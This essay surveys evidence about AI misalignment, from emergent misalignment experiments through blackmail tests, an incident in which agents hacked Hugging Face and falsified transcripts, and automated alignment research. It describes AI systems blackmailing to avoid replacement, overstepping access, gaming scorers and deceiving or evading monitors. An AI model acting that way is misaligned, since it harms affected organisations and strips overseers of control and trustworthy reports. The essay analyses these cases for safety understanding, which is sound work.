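In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security weakness. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so further training alone was not the cause. Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a stronger effect than insecure code.

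To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a method that breaks a network's internal activity into about two million features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that models learn patterns of behaviour from their training text and can act like different types of people. The insecure code seems to have strengthened a bad character that the network had already learned. Dario Amodei gives a similar explanation for why a version of Claude misbehaved after learning to cheat.

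Further training on just 200 examples of good behaviour completely removed the effect from the model trained on insecure code. OpenAI later found other features, some related to giving advice, that seem to protect against it (*Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*).

Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence of danger than the models' hostile answers suggest. The researchers deliberately chose bad training data, most of it artificial. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Rewarding a model for cheating on real programming tasks did not make it broadly misaligned, though it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. A model that states harmful plans in a chat is also easy to catch, unlike the system MIRI fears, which would hide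 its plans.

The experiments show that developers can choose every training example and still not know what a network will learn from them. Among models large enough to answer coherently, the larger ones generally became more misaligned.

A flaw can outlast several new releases. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and OpenAI published its explanation that June. By then OpenAI had released two generations of stronger reasoning models, o1 and o3. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect in a related model, o3-mini, just by rewarding it for wrong answers.

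Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing, and recruited forecasters to predict how the launch would affect the race between companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race. The delay in understanding emergent misalignment probably did little damage, since the remedy was simple and the misaligned models were experimental. A year's delay would matter much more if the flawed system were helping to train its successors.

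### From misaligned to dangerous

In a 2023 paper, Dung tries to work out what such failures imply about much stronger systems, using two main examples. The first is ChatGPT, which made false and offensive statements despite training meant to prevent them, and once insisted that 47 was larger than 64. The second is an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it found a place where it could score more by going in circles than by racing, while crashing into another boat and a wall.

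Dung first argues that these are failures of alignment, not ability. Racing normally is no harder than finding the loop, and a weaker agent might never have found it. ChatGPT often gave a better answer when users reworded the question, so it must already have had the necessary knowledge.

Dung concludes from these cases that misalignment is often hard to predict and fix, and sometimes hard to detect. Machine learning also normally produces some misalignment unless developers work to prevent it. Greater ability should make matters worse, because people would struggle to judge work more advanced than their own and the system would find more ways to exploit its reward. Like MIRI, he fears that a very capable system might behave well until it could defeat humans.

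Dung also gives two reasons why the risk might fall. Misaligned systems are less useful, so companies have less reason to deploy them, and a more capable system may learn more reliably from human feedback. An example shows how far the second reason goes. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and human raters prefer the wrong one on 5% of questions. A weak model gives the answer raters prefer 80% of the time, whichever kind of question it faces. It will be wrong on

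0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23

or 23% of questions, and raters will miss about a sixth of its errors. A stronger model that always gives the preferred answer will be wrong on only 5%, but raters will miss every error. It is much better overall, and its remaining faults are exactly the ones that feedback can't correct.

This supports Dung's claim that misalignment becomes harder to detect, but a model that repeats its raters' mistakes is still very different from one that seizes power. Under Dung's loose definition, a system has a goal whenever describing it that way helps us predict or understand what it does, so both ChatGPT and a chess program have goals. To resist correction, however, a system would need to keep its goal across many situations, plan how to achieve it, and realise that its operators might change it. ChatGPT's false statements and the boat's circles are not evidence of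 that kind of goal.

The argument therefore needs another reason to expect lasting goals in stronger systems. MIRI offers one when it argues that companies will train agents to persist with long tasks. Thorstad's objection that a system can have slightly wrong goals without being willing to disempower humanity also applies here. Dung claims only that alignment might be very difficult if people develop artificial general intelligence in the next few decades. The failures of 2023 support that claim but do not show that catastrophe is likely.

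### When GPT-4's ability becomes cheap

Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 13³, or roughly 2,000, in three years, so a job that cost $2,000 would then cost about a dollar.

The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) put the rate at 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows smoothly between those points and then stays at 4.7-fold, the price falls about 1,700-fold in the first three years. In the three years that start two years after the score is first reached, it falls only 100-fold.

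*The Price of Progress* (2025), which also uses Epoch's benchmark data, estimates a slower fall in price, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, or between 125-fold and 1,000-fold over three years. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that subsidy may explain some of the apparent fall, because AI companies sell at a loss. Another expected the cost of finished work to fall more slowly, since people still have to check it. On any of these estimates, though, almost anyone can now afford an ability that only a few companies could afford to offer in 2023.

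People can also run such systems themselves. Epoch AI reports in its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Running models locally removes the main advantage of sharing one network, because a developer can't correct, monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy. The owner can also fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and fine-tuning can make it misaligned by accident.

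Low prices make unreliable systems more useful to an attacker. Suppose a model carries out some attack successfully once in 10,000 attempts. A single attempt is hardly worth making, but if the price falls 2,000-fold, the same money buys 2,000 attempts and about an 18% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed, so if GPT-4 had no chance of surviving on its own, running it 2,000 times would not have helped.

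Defenders benefit too. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-4 read a piece of code, listed five weaknesses, including an insecure way of storing passwords, and suggested fixes. A volunteer who maintains free software and could never afford a security consultant can now run this kind of check on every change. GPT-4 may even have helped defenders more than attackers, because it was better at explaining weaknesses than at exploiting them, though later models are much better at both.

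Defenders can also use models far stronger than the cheap ones most attackers have. A bank with a 2026 frontier model has little to fear from software weaknesses that a GPT-4-class system can find, as long as the bank fixes them. But many organisations take months to install patches, and a phishing email only has to fool one employee.

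## What more capable models have done since GPT-4

Models released since GPT-4 misbehave less often in some tests, but their misbehaviour can do far more damage. In 2023 GPT-4 lied to a stranger about a CAPTCHA and still failed to log in. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in breaking into a real company's computers.

Controlled tests, real incidents and outside reviews each show part of this change. Researchers can repeat a test many times and count the failures, but a model may behave differently in an artificial situation than in a real one. Incidents have real consequences, but usually nobody knows how often models had the same opportunity and didn't take it. Outside reviewers can answer some of these questions using a company's private data, if the company gives them access and lets them publish.

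### Tests that set a model's goal against its overseers

In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, the model managed email for a fictional firm that had given it a goal to pursue. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Nobody suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

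The obvious objection is that the scenario was contrived, since Lynch and colleagues put the affair and the replacement in the same small set of emails and left the model few harmless ways to avoid being replaced. As in the insider-trading test of GPT-4, the model may have been continuing a familiar story. The researchers acknowledged the problem and knew of no similar blackmail in real use.

They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. If the model had only been playing along with an obvious story, we would expect more blackmail in the runs it thought were tests. However, the runs were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so they may have differed in other ways. The result also suggests that a test can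 make a model look safer than it is.

Training can greatly reduce this kind of behaviour. In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how often models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. They then trained the models to read and apply written principles against such actions. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

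But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the models' written reasoning to make them more aware of this possibility, and more common when the changes made them less aware of it. Some of the improvement therefore came from models noticing the test, but nobody could say exactly how much.

Even a real improvement of this size might not reduce total misbehaviour. A fall from 13% to 0.4% is roughly a 32-fold reduction, so if a company then ran 100 times as many agents on similar tasks, it would have about three times as many covert actions as before. More capable agents could also do more harm with each action.

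In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a less artificial test than either of these, without intending to put anyone at risk. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately left on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

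In the case that drew most attention, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models had detected that they were being tested.

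### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the programs were impossible to break into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

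Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

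Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting these flags would have given them perfect scores. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat this scorer, which OpenAI was not using.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, grew out of that effort. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. This seems to have been a higher priority than stealing answers, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. After one agent found a way in, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in, and they spread through the company's systems.

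About 700 agents eventually took part, including more than 90% of the 533 active on the board during the main part of the attack. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their "peers". One agent that refused called the attack malicious activity that it should avoid.

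Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. These agents were copies of the same few models with similar aims, so the group could lose one member and still achieve those aims. Instrumental convergence suggests that an agent will protect itself, but an overseer who watched only for self-protection would have missed this behaviour.

The agents also worked on falsifying their transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of those examined, contained false results that agents had inserted. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the method, but a more careful one would have been harder to spot. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the investigation adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as when one submitted malicious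 code with a misleading description. Whom the agents meant to deceive matters for judging their goals, but a false record would mislead a human overseer just as effectively as a scorer.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

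OpenAI had an earlier warning. In late June, agents took control of the same internal software store that they later used for messages, and in early July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the weakness and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased an earlier message board. It approved a restart on 7 July. The fix had closed one route but had not changed what the agents were inclined to do, and by the following evening new agents had set up another board without any of the old messages to guide them.

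The incident is strong evidence that capable systems can pursue a goal their developers did not intend, and that doing so can lead them to seek access, recruit help and tamper with records. It is much weaker evidence that they seek power for its own sake. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they focused less on Hugging Face once it yielded nothing useful about the scorer.

The circumstances also made cheating more likely. The agents were working on hacking tasks, many of which were impossible, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An unreleased research model did about 95% of the work, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, did the rest, so the problem was not confined to one experimental model. Companies will also keep giving agents impossible tasks, usually without realising it.

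The investigation left some of the most important questions open. OpenAI chose the investigation's dates and scope and could redact non-public information, though the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they noted. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have if it had.

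METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst ones. According to The Decoder, the researchers would investigate what motives lay behind the behaviour and how they arose from training. Their findings would be more informative about future systems than another account of how the agents got in.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI found in their own models

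Anthropic's models also got into other organisations' systems during tests, partly because of a misunderstanding. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model has not necessarily acquired a bad goal if it attacks a real system believing it to be a practice target.

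In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the configuration error and two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning", which means arguing towards a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in the documents published with earlier models, and they persisted in more capable ones.

It is hard to estimate a rate from these incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, while assembling other transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Four cases in 481 million is less than one in 100 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to attack anyone. When AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking task and an internet connection, the model overstepped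 in about one run in five. Neither figure measures how likely Claude is to misbehave when a customer gives it a difficult job and broad access.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its actions accurately.

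GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a newer model can be less aligned than the one before it, even at a company trying to prevent this. It also shows that testing can work, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch despite intense competition. The company released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

That sequence is reassuring only if the tests catch serious faults. Suppose one candidate model in five has a serious fault, and the company releases only those that pass its tests. If sound models always pass and the tests catch 80% of the faulty ones, about 5% of the released models will be faulty. If the fault includes behaving well during tests, so that the tests catch only 10% of faulty models, about 18% of the released models will be faulty, compared with 20% if there were no tests.

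### What METR concluded from inside the companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

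The Hugging Face attack two months later only partly fits that description. OpenAI knew the agents were running, because it had started them, but did not know what they were doing. The attack was large and lasted for days. Nothing suggests that the agents tried to survive a shutdown, so the attack did not test METR's judgement that a determined company could stop them.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This matters for the argument about takeover because an agent that cheats to finish a job usually has no reason to continue once the job is over, whereas one that wanted lasting power would have a reason to cheat on every job. METR gave little weight to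 experiments like the blackmail test and relied more on real incidents and on what it learned about the companies' training methods.

The evidence on monitoring was also mixed. The most advanced models still had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so people and other AI systems could usually read their plans. Companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour. But a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The researcher had one large advantage, because no one was monitoring the researcher's notes. If the monitors had had access to the notes, as they can to a model's written reasoning, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. Monitoring written reasoning depends on models continuing to reason in a form that people can read.

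Anthropic now rates the risk from its own models higher than it did in 2025. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by that summer's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These ratings are verbal judgements rather than measurements, but they rose, as someone worried about rising ability would expect.

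Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with several claims. The company thinks its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they were misaligned in this way, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations could change suddenly as they grow.

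METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

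METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and did not get METR to change its conclusions. The review is a second opinion on Anthropic's reasoning, and METR did not inspect the models for it.

METR agreed that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but its reason was that they were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason becomes weaker with each improvement in ability, so METR's agreement is little evidence that the models of 2027 will be safe. It would be stronger evidence if the 2026 models were safe because they had good goals, which the next generation might inherit.

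### Whether good behaviour now predicts good behaviour later

Most present models behave well most of the time, and Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how relevant that is. Patel called this disagreement an important crux of their debate. They considered whether superintelligent systems would be more like our descendants or more like invaders, and whether AI would become less nice as it became more powerful. Kokotajlo expects misaligned systems to be in charge within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, but Erdil does not.

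Someone could find present behaviour reassuring because models have had many chances to reveal a hidden goal. Companies run them on hundreds of millions of tasks and can read much of their reasoning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, which a system patiently planning to take power would have avoided. Developers also learn from failures. Schoen and colleagues used training to greatly reduce covert actions, and AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

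The other side can reply that nobody has seen what a model would do if it could take over. MIRI makes this point when it argues that people get only one try. GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that a model can behave well in conversation and still act harmfully elsewhere, since OpenAI considered it fit for the public and it joined an attack that agents recognised as unethical. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training improved a model's goals or taught it to game the tests.

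How much good behaviour should reassure us depends on how a dangerous system would behave. Let p be the chance that a system is dangerous before anyone tests it, and q the chance that a dangerous system would pass the tests. If a safe system always passes, the chance that a system that has passed is dangerous is

pq / (pq + 1 − p)

In the example of the faulty models, p was 20%, and raising q from 20% to 90% increased the result from about 5% to about 18%. The two sides can therefore disagree about how much the same record of good behaviour shows, because one thinks a dangerous model would have visibly misbehaved and the other thinks it would have behaved just as well.

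For present models, the optimists have the better evidence. The incidents suggest that when these models misbehave, they are often clumsy and leave evidence that people can read. If every copy of a widely used model shared a hidden plan, some trace of it would probably have appeared by now. But the formula requires the value of q for the system in question, and q should rise as models get better at recognising tests and concealing their intentions, so the value for strong systems can't be taken from the record of weak ones.

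Researchers could still find evidence that favoured one side by giving successive generations of models impossible tasks, in settings the models could not distinguish from real work, and counting how many admitted they were stuck. If the share rose steadily as ability increased, and serious cheating became rarer, that would support the view that developers are fixing the underlying problem. If the share rose only when models thought they were being tested, that would suggest they were learning when to behave.

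Kokotajlo's side would gain strong support if an agent doing ordinary work for unrelated customers quietly kept securing, across all those jobs, access that it did not need and that would last after the work ended. That would be evidence of a lasting goal, which neither the blackmail test nor the Hugging Face attack provides. One well-documented case would matter more than many cases of cheating on a single task. No single result could be as reassuring as that case would be worrying, because a model that behaved well might not have had an opportunity worth taking.

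Researchers could investigate the dispute over the newer models in AISI's test sooner. They could repeat the test after making the models less able to recognise an evaluation, while keeping them away from real people's computers. If the models still behaved well, better training would be the more likely explanation for their improvement. If they behaved like Mythos 5, much of the apparent improvement would have come from recognising the test.

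## Can alignment research keep pace with capability?

Suppose researchers need five years at today's pace to learn how to align a certain kind of AI system, and general progress in AI will also take five years to produce it. They would finish just in time. If automated research cuts the time to produce the system to six months, alignment research has to go ten times faster to finish in time.

Extra labour can't speed up every part of alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) explains that a researcher has to propose a training method, run the experiment, and check that the fix works in unfamiliar situations without damaging the model's general ability. Somebody has to notice the failure first, and researchers later have to find out whether the fix still works on the next model, which may not exist yet. OpenAI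 published its explanation of emergent misalignment about a year after releasing GPT-4o.

Suppose one of the five years consists of this kind of waiting. Even an unlimited number of researchers would then need at least a year, and would miss the six-month deadline. If developers slowed down so that the system arrived after two years, researchers would have to do the other four years of work in the remaining year. Faster progress would shorten some of the waiting by bringing the next model sooner, but people would still need time to run into rare faults and understand them.

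Alignment researchers can't do all of their work before AI becomes more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), points out in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment has depended heavily on general progress in AI. For example, researchers could not monitor a model's written reasoning until developers had built models that reason in writing. Some methods that would work on a superintelligence may likewise need systems that nobody has built yet.

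### How developers align models now

Reinforcement learning from human feedback goes wrong wherever people prefer a bad answer, which will happen more often as models take on work that their raters don't understand. Developers now usually have another AI model judge instead. It compares each action with a written set of principles, which companies call a "spec" or a "constitution", and the developer rewards the model accordingly. An AI judge is faster than a person and often better informed. But if it is less well informed than the model it is judging, it can also prefer bad answers, as human raters do.

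Pachocki considers this approach very effective in the average case but brittle, because training can't cover every situation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to one boundary they had learned, not to manipulate people, but still broke into the company's computers, against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

Developers also use what a model has already learned from human writing. They can add training text that encourages good conduct, or steer the model towards a decent character among the many it could imitate. Pachocki worries that the resulting good conduct may not survive further training. A model trained to achieve very hard objectives can learn to use decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever works. He thinks recent security incidents involving another company's model were probably an example.

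Better graders, the programs or models that decide whether an attempt succeeded, address reward hacking more directly. For instance, a grader for programming tasks can check that the model has not deleted the failing tests. But people can only write checks for tricks they know about, and a more capable model will find tricks that nobody has thought of.

Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, so Pachocki thinks the ability to check a model is arguably even more important than the methods for training it. OpenAI's main bet is on reading the model's written reasoning. It rewards the outcome and tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there.

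OpenAI's own evaluations indicate that monitoring its models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable. The models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and the company often has to supervise those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more reasoning without writing it down.

Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, might reveal what a model's written reasoning leaves out, and OpenAI is working on monitors with direct access to those internals. Pachocki compares this research to neuroscience, which can explain many small mechanisms without explaining the brain as a whole. OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" feature partly because they had misaligned models to compare with the ordinary GPT-4o. They could not make such a comparison for a fault nobody had noticed.

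Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that standard behavioural tests of alignment recently failed to distinguish models in commercial use from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

Paul Christiano was correspondingly gloomy in November 2026. In Patel's summary of their interview, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together could have better odds than any one alone, but the gain would be smaller if they all failed for the same reason, such as people's inability to recognise a bad answer.

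Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future systems. He thought it would be a close call whether to prefer the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection or those of a typical person.

### The case for automating alignment research

Patel says the remaining hope is that AI systems will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion. That sounds circular, since people would be relying on AI to tell them how to make AI reliable. Joe Carlsmith argues for this approach in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which also examines how it could fail.

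If AI systems greatly accelerate AI capabilities research while scarce and slow human researchers do all the safety work, Carlsmith expects the humans to run out of time unless alignment turns out to be easy. Slowing capabilities research would help, but he worries that a long worldwide pause will be hard to achieve.

Carlsmith's goal is a system that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such a system would be much less capable than a superintelligence. Anyone who knew how to build an aligned superintelligence could also build this weaker system, so aligning it can't be harder, and he thinks it would be much easier. People would then have to align only the weaker system by themselves, and would have a huge workforce of expert-level AI systems to help them align a superintelligence.

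This workforce could also be available in time. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control could also do expert alignment research, and notes that such an AI would eventually have to align its own successors. So for some period before a loss of control, somebody would probably have an AI that could do this research, and would need to get it to do so on people's behalf.

Many businesses will pay for better ways to assess the results of AI scientists. A drug company, for example, has little use for an AI scientist whose results nobody can assess. These methods might still come too late, because research that makes AI more capable is easier to score than most science and could be automated earlier.

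### Two experiments in which agents beat people

Anthropic has tried the idea on problems with a clear measure of success. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment on a small-scale version of the problem of supervising a superintelligence. A weak AI model judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and was often wrong. The researchers had to use its judgements to train a stronger model. The weak model stood in for humans, and the strong one for an AI that knows more than they do.

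They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers, and s is the accuracy it reaches with only the weak model's help. If w were 60% and c were 80%, s would be 64.6% at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4% at a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

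The agents had far more working hours than the two people and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They also looked for shortcuts. On a set of mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without learning anything from the weak model. On programming problems, they identified which solutions came from the same AI model and which of those models tended to be right.

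The agents' best method for the chat problem also worked on mathematics and programming when Wen and colleagues transferred it, so it was not specific to one dataset. Another method worked only on mathematics. A third, which had scored 0.78, produced an improvement too small to distinguish from noise when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not adapted it well enough, but the agents had not yet produced a gain that Anthropic could use.

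Chen and colleagues chose problems closer to everyday alignment work. They listed ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train it out of a small model. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip.

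A separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability. It calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that achieved 90% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scored zero, so agents could not succeed by doing well on only one test.

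For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Across all ten failures, the agents' best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the benefits carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

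The people were at a serious disadvantage because they had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and learn from each one. Choosing the highest of 150 scores also exaggerates how good a method is. If all 150 methods were equally good, and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues accept both criticisms and do not treat the result as a direct contest between agents and people. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, so it is affordable to let agents try many more ideas.

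Monitoring detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others hid a forbidden step, such as using the benchmark's own data, from the AI reviewer that had to approve their code.

Together, the experiments make a tenfold speed-up believable for problems that have a good test. They provide much less evidence about how quickly anyone can devise the tests. People chose or built the benchmarks in both experiments, and Wen and colleagues expect devising tests to become the main bottleneck.

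### Research that nobody can grade

Some of the most important alignment questions may never have a good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that even if the AI systems doing alignment research are not trying to sabotage anything, a company could end up with a large body of convincing research that wrongly concludes its next system is safe.

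The company needs a reliable estimate of the chance that the new system is secretly pursuing its own goals. It can't measure this directly without giving the system a real opportunity to do great harm, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how much the results reveal about the new system, and experts can disagree about this or all make the same mistake.

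Like MIRI, Bowkis and colleagues warn that researchers may not be able to learn from such a mistake, because the evidence for it might be a misaligned system that the company has already deployed. Researchers trying to make models more capable have an easier time, since they can learn what to change from a disappointing benchmark score, which does no harm.

When AI systems do alignment research, their errors may also be harder to spot than those of human researchers. Training on human approval doesn't remove the mistakes that reviewers miss, and agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

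Many of today's AI errors are easier to find than a false conclusion about how a future superintelligence will behave. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible programming tasks, the model falsely reported success in 29% of cases. A supervisor can discover this by running the program, but can't run a similar test on a system that doesn't exist yet.

Checking one AI's work with another helps less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose a company has three studies of a new system, and each would miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if half of each study's misses come from an assumption that all three share, the chance that all three miss the fault is about 10%, because they fail together whenever the assumption is wrong. A thousand more studies with the same assumption would make the evidence look much stronger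 but leave that figure almost unchanged.

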